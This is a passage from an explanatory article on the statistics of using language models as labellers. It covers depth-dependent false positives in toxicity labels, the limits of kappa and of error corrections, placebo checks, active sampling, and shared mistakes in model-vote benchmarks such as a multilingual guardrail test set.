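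Detoxify also flagged comments containing "you" too often, but it added few false positives in absolute terms, and its labels showed almost no trend with depth. If Perspective behaved similarly, this bias probably didn't create the older findings about toxic conversations. The greater risk is that researchers will repeat those studies with a language model and conclude that conversations have changed. For example, each time thread length doubled, toxicity rose by 0.15 points with the crowd's labels and by 1.93 points with Haiku's.

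Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on other English-language collections, asking it to judge the same trait that people had originally labelled in each one. "Extra flags" is how many percentage points more often Haiku flagged harmless texts that contained "you" than those that did not.

| Collection | What people labelled | Extra flags on "you" | Slope, human labels | Slope, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
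| News comments | Toxicity | 16.9 | −0.12 | +0.93 |
| Reddit threads | Abuse | 5.4 | +0.41 | +0.12 |
| Reddit conversations found by hate keywords | Hate speech | 2.9 | −2.52 | −1.19 |
| Gab conversations found by hate keywords | Hate speech | 5.9 | −1.95 | −1.01 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | Personal attacks | 7.8 | +3.74 | +3.06 |
| Chatbot dialogues | Unsafe messages | −0.2* | +1.02 | +0.52 |

*Measured with the general question about toxicity.

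The bias appeared on every forum but not in the chatbot dialogues, where more than half of the harmless messages contain "you" at every stage. It reversed the trend only on the news comments. Elsewhere, Haiku's slopes had the same sign as the human slopes but were closer to zero.

### Errors that differ between groups

In the section on social science tasks, a model's errors only shrank the measured difference between two groups when the error rates were the same in both, but could create a false difference when the rates differed. A single formula covers both cases and follows from the first section's formula for the share of texts a model flags.

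Write p₁ and p₂ for the toxic shares of two groups, r₁ and r₂ for recall in each, and f₁ and f₂ for the false-positive rates. Let r and f be the rates for the whole collection. Subtracting one group's flagged share from the other's gives

measured difference = (r − f) × (p₂ − p₁)
 + (f₂ − f) × (1 − p₂) − (f₁ − f) × (1 − p₁)
 + (r₂ − r) × p₂ − (r₁ − r) × p₁

The first line is the true difference between the groups, shrunk by the model's average errors. The second line arises because the model's false-positive rate differs between the groups, and the third because its recall differs.

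Suppose 8% of comments are toxic, both near the top of threads and deeper down. A model catches 80% of the toxic comments in both places, but its false-positive rate is 12% near the top and 20% deeper down.

| Per 1,000 comments | Near the top | Deeper down |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 64 | 64 |
| Non-toxic but flagged | 110 | 184 |
| Total flagged | 174 (17.4%) | 248 (24.8%) |

The model's labels show a difference of 7.4 points where none exists. The first and third lines of the formula are zero, and the second is 0.92 × (20% − 12%), or 7.4 points.

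Because toxic comments are rare here, a one-point gap in the false-positive rate shifts the measured difference by 0.92 points, while a one-point gap in recall shifts it by only 0.08.

Yue and Vance prove the same result for trends. A slope is a weighted sum of the labels. Comments deeper than average have positive weights, shallower ones have negative weights, and those furthest from the average have the largest weights in either direction. Haiku's labels showed a false rise of 1.05 points, of which 0.94 came from false positives that became more common with depth.

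### Why kappa cannot rule out a false trend

Cohen's kappa depends only on how many comments fall into each cell of the agreement table, not on where in the conversation they are. Suppose the two groups in the example are the same size, and three models each catch 80% of toxic comments.

| Model | False-positive rate near the top | False-positive rate deeper down | Measured difference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
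| A | 12% | 20% | +7.4 points | 0.37 |
| B | 16% | 16% | 0 | 0.37 |
| C | 20% | 12% | −7.4 points | 0.37 |

All three models make the same number of each kind of mistake and so have the same accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but only model B's labels give the right answer about depth.

A high kappa narrows the range of possible slopes but may not show whether the slope is positive or negative. If a model flags as many of the 1.25 million comments as the crowd and reaches a kappa of 0.9, it still makes about 8,800 false positives and 8,800 misses. The slope is largest when the false positives are as deep as possible and the misses are as close to the top as possible, and smallest when the reverse is true. Yue and Vance calculated that the slope from such a model's labels could be anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, while the slope from the human labels is −0.12. At a kappa of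 0.5, the range is from −3.02 to +7.12.

The distortion was usually smaller when kappa was higher, and real models' errors don't fall in the pattern that would distort results most. None of the classifiers with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend found in the human labels or produced a significant trend where those labels showed none. Checking kappa would also have given some warning here, because every language model had a lower kappa with the crowd than a single crowd worker did (0.43).

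But kappa was a poor guide to choosing among the language models. The two Claude models agreed best with the crowd and had the largest false rises. Similarly, when Yue and Vance compared four prompts for Haiku, adding eight labelled examples gave the best kappa, raising it from 0.25 to 0.27, but also added 0.29 points to the false rise. A researcher could avoid this problem by checking agreement separately at each depth.

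### Why the usual correction made matters worse

The standard correction for label errors estimates recall and the false-positive rate from a random human-labeled sample, then divides the measured difference by recall minus the false-positive rate. This reverses the shrinking in the first line of the formula, but it also enlarges the other two lines, because it divides them by a number below one.

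In the worked example, the false-positive rate over both groups is 16%, so the correction increases the false difference from 7.4 points to 7.4 / (0.80 − 0.16), or 11.5 points. Haiku had a recall of 65.1% and a false-positive rate of 18.8%, so the correction more than doubled its rise, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

Yue and Vance simulated the correction for 471 combinations of labeller, dataset and trend, with 2,000 human labels each time. In 56% of the cases where they could calculate the correction, it moved the estimate further from the human value. For at least half of the combinations, the corrected 95% interval almost never contained the human value.

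Using each group's own error rates avoids the problem. The toxic share is (17.4 − 12) / (80 − 12) near the top and (24.8 − 20) / (80 − 20) deeper down, which is 8% in both cases. But this requires enough human labels in each group, and researchers have to know in advance which groups they want to compare.

### Placebo statistics

Yue and Vance take only the comments that people consider non-toxic and calculate how the model's flags vary with depth. Every flag in this group is a false positive, so a trend shows that the model's errors depend on depth, just as an apparent drug effect in a placebo group points to a problem with the trial.

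For Haiku, this placebo slope was 1.02 points per level. Some comments that most raters accept are borderline, and these could be more common at certain depths, so Yue and Vance included a single crowd worker for comparison, whose slope was 0.01.

The check requires fewer human labels when most texts are harmless. In the worked example, a researcher who found 500 non-toxic comments in each group would expect the model to flag about 60 near the top and 100 deeper down, a difference of 8 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4.5. If 8% of comments are toxic, finding 500 non-toxic ones would take about 545 human labels per group. The check doesn't detect differences in recall between groups, which matter more when the category is common.

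### Choosing which comments people label

If a model fails the placebo check, researchers can still use its labels by correcting them with a random sample of comments labeled by people, as in prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, uses the same kind of correction but has people label the comments that are most informative about the trend.

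The model and a few cheap classifiers first score every comment. People label a pilot sample, which uses a tenth of the budget, and a statistical model learns from it to predict the remaining human labels. Threadsafe then draws four more batches and updates the predictions after each one. For a slope, a comment's chance of selection is roughly proportional to

distance from the average depth × √(p × (1 − p))

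where p is the predicted probability that people will call it toxic. A comment four levels from the average is twice as likely to be chosen as one two levels away. At the same depth, a comment with a probability of 50% is about 3.6 times as likely to be chosen as one with 2%. At least a tenth of each batch is random, so every comment has some chance of selection.

Like the two older methods, the final estimate uses the human labels to correct the model's predictions. For trends like these, all three are right on average, no matter how biased the model is. The table shows the typical margin of error for the news comments, centered on the true human slope of −0.12.

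| Comments people label | Margin of error | Typical 95% interval | Rules out Haiku's +0.93? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.34 | −1.46 to +1.22 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | −0.66 to +0.42 | Yes |
| 8,000 | 0.16 | −0.28 to +0.04 | Yes |

A thousand labels are enough to reject Haiku's rise, but even 8,000 can't distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.

Yue and Vance tested the method on seven fully labelled datasets, one of which was a sample of another. They ran 500 simulated audits for each of 55 combinations of labeller and dataset. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, the 95% intervals contained the human value 94.9% of the time on average and 91.6% in the worst case. With 250 labels, the worst case was 55% for *PPI++* and 79% for design-based supervised learning. Both methods choose texts uniformly at random, so a small sample includes few comments from short threads, which affect a trend by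 thread length the most.

Threadsafe's intervals for these trends were also about three-quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning, an older method that would need roughly 1.8 times as many labels to match them. The researchers chose Threadsafe's settings using other labellers on the same datasets, so the gain could be smaller on new data.

Each human label in these audits combines the votes of all of a comment's raters, so 1,000 labels represent roughly 4,000 judgements or more. Using one rater per comment made the intervals 1.53 times as wide. Labelling about 2,300 comments with one rater each would bring the intervals back to about their original width with fewer judgements, but the result would describe the average rater's view rather than the majority's.

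For some questions, the number of raters changes the answer. Yue and Vance also measured how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it replies to is toxic. The ratio was 2.39 with all the raters' votes but 1.63 with one rater per comment, because random disagreement between raters weakens the association. Haiku's ratio was 1.80, which is too low if the standard is all the votes and too high if it is a single rater.

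## Web pages and safety prompts: checking labels without human ones

Threadsafe and the other corrections need human labels, often hundreds for each question. A project with a dozen categories or languages may not be able to afford that many, and some researchers doubt that human labels would be better than a model's. They check models against each other instead.

### Labels for 23.6 billion web pages

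*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) labels 23.6 billion web documents so that developers of language models can use a simple filter to pick out training text on a subject such as mathematics. Each document has labels in 12 categories, such as its subject, its type, the depth of its reasoning and the education a reader needs.

The researchers used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the reference. They compared three open models with it on about 2,900 documents and chose Qwen2.5-32B, which reached an average kappa of 0.74 and ran fast enough. Qwen labelled about 100 million documents. The researchers then trained a model about one-sixtieth the size of Qwen on a sample of those labels and used it to label the whole collection.

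To justify using models as the reference, Hojel and colleagues had six people label 1,150 documents in four of the 12 categories. Two groups of three labelled 575 documents each. The table gives kappas averaged over the four categories. The models here were Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

| Pair | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| A person and a model | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
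| The two models | – | 0.81 | – |

All six people agreed more with each model than with anyone in their own group. This is what we would expect if the models were simply more careful. Suppose there are two equally common categories and labellers make independent mistakes. If one labeller is right on a share a of the documents and another on a share b, then

kappa = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

If people are right 84% of the time and models 95%, kappa is 0.46 between two people, 0.81 between two models and 0.61 between a person and a model. These figures are close to the real ones. (The match is only rough, because the real categories have more than two values and annotators could give two labels per category, with any overlap counting as agreement.)

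But the same kappas could arise if people and models were all following the wrong cue. Suppose they judge the depth of a page's reasoning by whether it contains formulas, and people follow that cue 84% of the time and models 95%. The table would look the same, but the models' labels would be consistent because they track which pages contain formulas rather than how deep the reasoning is.

So the check, like the alternative annotator test, supports only the modest claim that, on average over these four categories, the models' labels are probably closer to people's shared view than one person's labels are. The average could also hide a category that the models label poorly.

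Humans did not check the other eight categories, including technical correctness, on which Qwen's kappa with the reference was only 0.52. Nobody compared the human labels with those of GPT-4o, which supplied half of the reference, or with those of the small model that labelled the final dataset. Overall, the small model matched the reference almost as well as Qwen did. But on a random set of documents, its kappa for the category of errors left over from converting web pages to text was 0.27, compared with Qwen's 0.74.

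Hojel and colleagues also ran two checks that didn't require people to label documents one by one. For the first, they listed 42 web addresses that people had judged to contain almost only mathematics. The small model gave the mathematics label to 97.6% of the 12,835 pages from these addresses and to only about 0.5% of all pages. This is good evidence that the model recognises obvious mathematics, but little evidence of how well it handles harder cases, such as an economics page with some algebra.

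The other check was whether the labels were useful. A small language model solved 21.3% of a set of school mathematics problems after further training on pages selected using labels for subject, type, reasoning and correctness. The same model solved 4.8% after further training on general web text, and 26.4% with the best dataset from a specialised mathematics pipeline. Labels that were mostly noise could not have produced this improvement over general web text. But the filter combined several labels, so the result doesn't show that each one measures what its name suggests.

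### When a majority of models is wrong

Many projects combine several models by majority vote. Suppose three models each label 90% of yes/no items correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err on the same item:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If they always err on the same items, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the vote achieves nothing.

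Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three models mislabel the same 5% of items and make independent mistakes on the rest, and each is 90% accurate overall.

| The models' mistakes | Majority wrong | Items on which all three agree | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 73% | 0.1% |
| Half of them shared | 5.8% | 86% | 5.8% |
| All shared | 10% | 100% | 10% |

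When mistakes are independent, keeping only unanimous items removes nearly all of them. When half are shared, it removes none of the shared ones, and the error rate stays at 5.8% because the dataset also shrinks. Adding models doesn't solve this. With five models and a rule that at least four must agree, the error rate among the remaining items is about 0.05% if mistakes are independent, but 5.1% if all five mislabel the same 5% of items.

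### How far models share their mistakes

The main point of *Benchmark Illusion* is that models with similar scores get different questions wrong. The paper compared models on two multiple-choice tests with known answers, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 subjects) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Even models that were right more than 60% of the time disagreed with each other on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions.

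Judging by the same figures, the models also seem to share many mistakes. Two models that were each right on 70% of questions and made independent mistakes would disagree on at least 42%, more than any of these pairs did. More accurate models would disagree less, but two equally accurate models with independent mistakes would each have to be right on about 91% of questions to disagree on only 16%, as the closest pair did. If the models in that pair were each 70% accurate, they would give the same wrong answer to at least 14% of questions, because they agreed on 84% and could both be right on at most 70%. The paper doesn't report how often models gave the same wrong answer.

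Its two reanalyses of published studies show both patterns. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils, human raters' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44. When eight models rescored the essays, the effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. If the human scores were right, all eight models underestimated the effect, and averaging their estimates could not have corrected the error.

The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. The original labels suggested that it does, as did several models' labels, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B suggested the opposite. On half of the news items, Gemma's labels differed from those of GPT-OSS-120B, which supported the original finding.

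Combining models works best when their biases point in opposite directions. In a simulation, *Benchmark Illusion* used three labellers to look for a drug's side effect in patients' records.

| Labeller | Side effects missed, treated patients | Side effects missed, untreated patients | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (also raises false alarms) | 15% | 15% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 25% | 1% | 0.37 |
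| 3 | 3% | 30% | 1.43 |

The paper didn't test a majority vote among the three labellers. If their mistakes were otherwise independent, the majority would miss 4.7% of side effects in treated patients and 4.9% in untreated ones, and the bias would almost vanish. If labeller 3 had the same bias as labeller 2, the majority would miss 12% in treated patients and 0.3% in untreated ones, and the drug would still look safer than it is.

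### Safety prompts without the disputed ones

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a vote to label a test for guardrails, which are models that flag unsafe requests to a chatbot or unsafe responses from it. They extracted safety rules from AI laws and guidelines for 13 language settings, then had language models write requests and responses that broke or followed a rule. The finished benchmark has 51,000 items.

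Five models labelled each item: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen-3.5 Plus, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model saw the item and its rule and answered "safe", "unsafe" or "ambiguous". Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four models gave it the same label, either "safe" or "unsafe". They don't report how many items they discarded.

Discarding disputed items changes what the benchmark measures, though there is a good reason to do it, since it seems unfair to mark a guardrail wrong when the correct label is in doubt. Suppose a collection has 700 clear items and 300 borderline ones, and a four-of-five rule removes 240 of the borderline ones.

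| Guardrail | Right on clear items | Right on borderline items | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the remaining 760 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 84.5% | 92.2% |
| B | 92% | 80% | 88.4% | 91.1% |

B does better on the full collection, but A does better on the filtered one. Filtering also makes both look more accurate than they would be in use, where borderline requests still arrive. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by reporting how many items they discarded and publishing the disputed ones as a separate set.

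The remaining items are those that were clear to five large models that were given the relevant rule. They can still be hard for guardrails, as the best guardrail in the study caught only about half of the unsafe responses.

To check the labels, Zhao and colleagues drew 20 items of each of four types in each language setting, 1,040 in all, and ten people labelled each item. People's individual answers matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time. Agreement was 88.1% for simple requests, 82.8% both for requests rewritten to sound professional and for requests with added text designed to fool a guardrail, and 72.6% for responses.

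As in the first section, agreement with fallible people doesn't show how accurate the model's labels are. Agreement would be about 82% if every label were right and people were right 82% of the time, but also if the model and people were each right 90% of the time and erred independently.

Having ten answers per item helps to separate these cases. Suppose all the response labels were right and every response were equally hard, so that each person had a 72.6% chance of agreeing with the label. A majority of the ten would then match about 89% of the labels. The majority actually matched 82.7%, counting ties as failures. People's disagreements with the labels were therefore concentrated on particular responses, which were either unusually hard or mislabelled. An expert could find out which by reading the roughly 45 responses whose labels lacked majority support.

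The human check covers only items kept after the vote, so it can't show what the discarded items were like. People also had to answer yes or no, while the models could label an item ambiguous.

### Scoring a model with labels it helped to make

Suppose five models label yes/no items by tossing coins. At least four of them will agree on 37.5% of the items. If a researcher keeps only those items and scores the five models against the consensus, the models will average 83%. A sixth coin-tossing model that took no part in the vote will score 50%.

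The advantage is smaller for good models, but it doesn't disappear. If five models are each 90% accurate with independent mistakes, each scores 92.9% on the items where at least four of them agree, while an equally accurate outsider scores 90.0%. That gap is large enough to change a ranking. Leaving a model out of the vote when scoring it fixes this, although models with similar training may still raise each other's scores through their votes. As the Enron section showed, scoring against a single model's labels is an extreme case of the same problem, because that model would score 100%.

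Zhao and colleagues didn't rank the five labelling models, but they trained their own guardrail, BabelGuard, partly on items those models had labelled, and it then scored highest on the benchmark. One of their experiments gives an idea of how much this helped. They trained an early version of the 7-billion-parameter BabelGuard without a random tenth of the rules, then tested it on items about those rules. The table compares F1 scores with those of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, the strongest of the other guardrails on these items. All three had the relevant rule in the prompt.

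| Items | BabelGuard, all rules | Early BabelGuard, unseen rules | gpt-oss-safeguard, all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Rewritten requests | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Responses | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

BabelGuard had no lead on rules it hadn't seen. The comparison is rough, because the middle column covers fewer rules and an unfinished version of the model. Still, much of BabelGuard's advantage on these items probably came from learning how the five labelling models applied these particular rules. It kept a clear lead on requests with added attack text, catching 70% under unseen rules, compared with 43% for gpt-oss-safeguard under all rules.

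GPT-5 also extracted the rules from the laws, rewrote 1,000 unsafe responses as safe ones, wrote the explanations that BabelGuard learned to imitate, and was one of three models that graded BabelGuard's explanations. If GPT-5 misread a law, the same misreading could affect the rule, the label and the grade. Zhao and colleagues did have legal professionals compare a sample of rules with the original laws, and the professionals gave the rules an average of 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy.

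### Estimating error rates from three labellers

In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) use the pattern of agreement among three or more labellers to estimate how often each one errs, then correct for those errors rather than assuming the majority label is right.

The kappa formula from the web documents shows how this is possible. Suppose again that two categories are equally common, and that labellers A, B and C make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on both categories. If A is right on a share a of the texts, then

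(2a − 1)² = kappa of A and B × kappa of A and C / kappa of B and C

If the three kappas are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, the right-hand side is 0.81, so A is right 95% of the time. The other pairs then give 90% for B and 80% for C, without anyone having to supply a correct label.

The full method works even when one category is more common than the other or a labeller is more accurate on one of them. Three yes/no labellers can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of positive texts, and each labeller's recall and false-positive rate. Telling which category is which takes one further assumption, such as that a particular labeller flags positive texts more often than negative ones.

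The method then corrects each label's measured share as in the first section, by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing the result by recall minus the false-positive rate.

For a labeller with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, a "yes" becomes 1.14 and a "no" becomes −0.29. These values average 1 over texts that belong to the category and 0 over the rest. With three labellers, whose corrected labels for a text are x, y and z, the final value is

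xy + xz + yz − 2xyz

If the labellers never erred, the combination would be the majority vote. In practice, it limits the harm from small mistakes in the estimated error rates. Researchers can use the result in a regression, much as they would the corrected values from design-based supervised learning. Adding labellers usually makes the estimate more precise, but adding one that can barely tell the categories apart can make it less precise.

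The method relies on the labellers making mistakes independently. Egami and Shin acknowledge that language models' mistakes are correlated, so they require independence only among texts with the same true label and the same measured features, such as length, style or difficulty. If all the models do worse on long emails, the method can estimate separate error rates for long and short ones. It fails if the models err on the same long emails for a reason that the features don't capture.

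Egami and Shin suggest using different model families and choosing each model's prompt at random to make independence more plausible. They report that the method performed well in a validation study where the independence assumption held only approximately.

The method can still be badly wrong without any warning. The three models in the voting example are each 90% accurate and share half of their mistakes. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of items, so if the two categories are equally common, the method estimates that each model is 95% accurate. If they shared all their mistakes, the estimate would be 100%. Three labellers provide just enough information to estimate the error rates, so there is none left to test the assumption that their mistakes are independent.

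Such a test is possible with more than three labellers. It can reveal mistakes that only some models share, but not a misreading common to them all. If every model labels marketing emails as urgent when "urgent" appears in the subject line, the method will precisely estimate how many emails are urgent by that mistaken standard.

### Rebuilding a text from its label

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) proposes a test that needs only one model. If a label, such as "negative" for a news item, captures what matters about a text, the model should be able to use the label to write a similar text.

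1. The model writes many negative news items.
2. A program measures how similar each one is to the original, by comparing embeddings, and averages the results.
3. The program repeats this with a newly written negative item in place of the original, many times over, to find out how similar such texts normally are.
4. If the original's average similarity is below the lowest 5% of those values, the researcher rejects the label.

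The researcher can also describe the original's style and length to the model, so that the new texts don't differ from it in irrelevant ways.

The result counts only if the model meets two conditions. First, when the model labels a text that it wrote for a given label, it should nearly always return the same label. Hansen calls this annotation backtranslation. Second, the texts it writes for different labels must be clearly different, which is the separation condition. A model that wrote the same kind of text for every label could confirm a wrong label. Hansen found that larger and newer models met the conditions more often.

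The procedure for testing separation is flawed, though, because it measures how similar one label's texts are to another's and compares the result with repeated measurements of the same two sets. With two labels and the usual 5% threshold, it would report a problem about 5% of the time, regardless of how similar the texts were. A better test would compare the similarity between labels with the similarity within each label.

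A model could pass even a sound test of separation while getting every label wrong. Hansen describes a model that swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes texts from labels. It labels a positive text "negative", then writes another positive text from that label, so the reconstruction looks excellent. Hansen considers this very unlikely because the two errors have to cancel out exactly.

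Matching errors are more likely when the same model labels and reconstructs the emails, since one misinterpreted label can cause both errors. If a model treats 1 as "very urgent" when the researcher meant "not urgent", it will label urgent emails 1 and write urgent emails when asked for a 1. A slightly wrong definition may be a more common problem. A model that treats any email containing the word "urgent" as urgent will write emails containing that word and then label them urgent. It meets both conditions, and its reconstructions of marketing emails may be quite good. The test shows that a label has a stable meaning for the model, but that meaning may differ from the one in the codebook.

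The test can also reject correct labels. An email about a broken printer may well be urgent, but the label "urgent" doesn't mention printers, so the reconstructions could be about anything. Giving the model more details from the original would make the reconstructions more similar to it, even if the label were wrong. The test therefore works better for labels that describe much of a text's content, such as the topic of a short news item, than for labels that describe a minor feature.

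### Training on unanimous labels

Shared mistakes matter less when the labels are used only to train a classifier and a separate test can measure the classifier's performance. In an accounting study from November 2026, a classifier trained on labels that all the models agreed on did about as well as one trained on human labels.

The voting example shows why this can work. If a single model that is 90% accurate labels 1,000 texts, about 100 of the labels will be wrong. If three such models make independent mistakes, they will agree on 730 texts and be wrong on only one of those. The classifier loses the other 270 texts for training, probably including many of the hardest. If the models share half of their mistakes, they will agree on 858 texts and be wrong on about 50. Those errors are also consistent, and classifiers tend to learn consistent errors.

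BabelGuard is another example, though its labels required agreement from four of five models rather than unanimity. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version only on their own benchmark's training items, it averaged an F1 of 0.79 on six other safety benchmarks, compared with 0.77 for the best existing guardrail they tested. This is better evidence that the labels are useful than BabelGuard's scores on its own benchmark, because the five models' vote did not decide the labels on the other six.

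Any such test should include texts on which the labelling models disagreed, because such texts were missing from the classifier's training data. People can also look for mistakes the models share by labelling a random sample of the texts on which the models agreed, without seeing the models' labels. In the example where the models share half of their mistakes, careful readers would find about 17 errors in 300 such texts. If they found none, the error rate among these texts would probably be below 1%.
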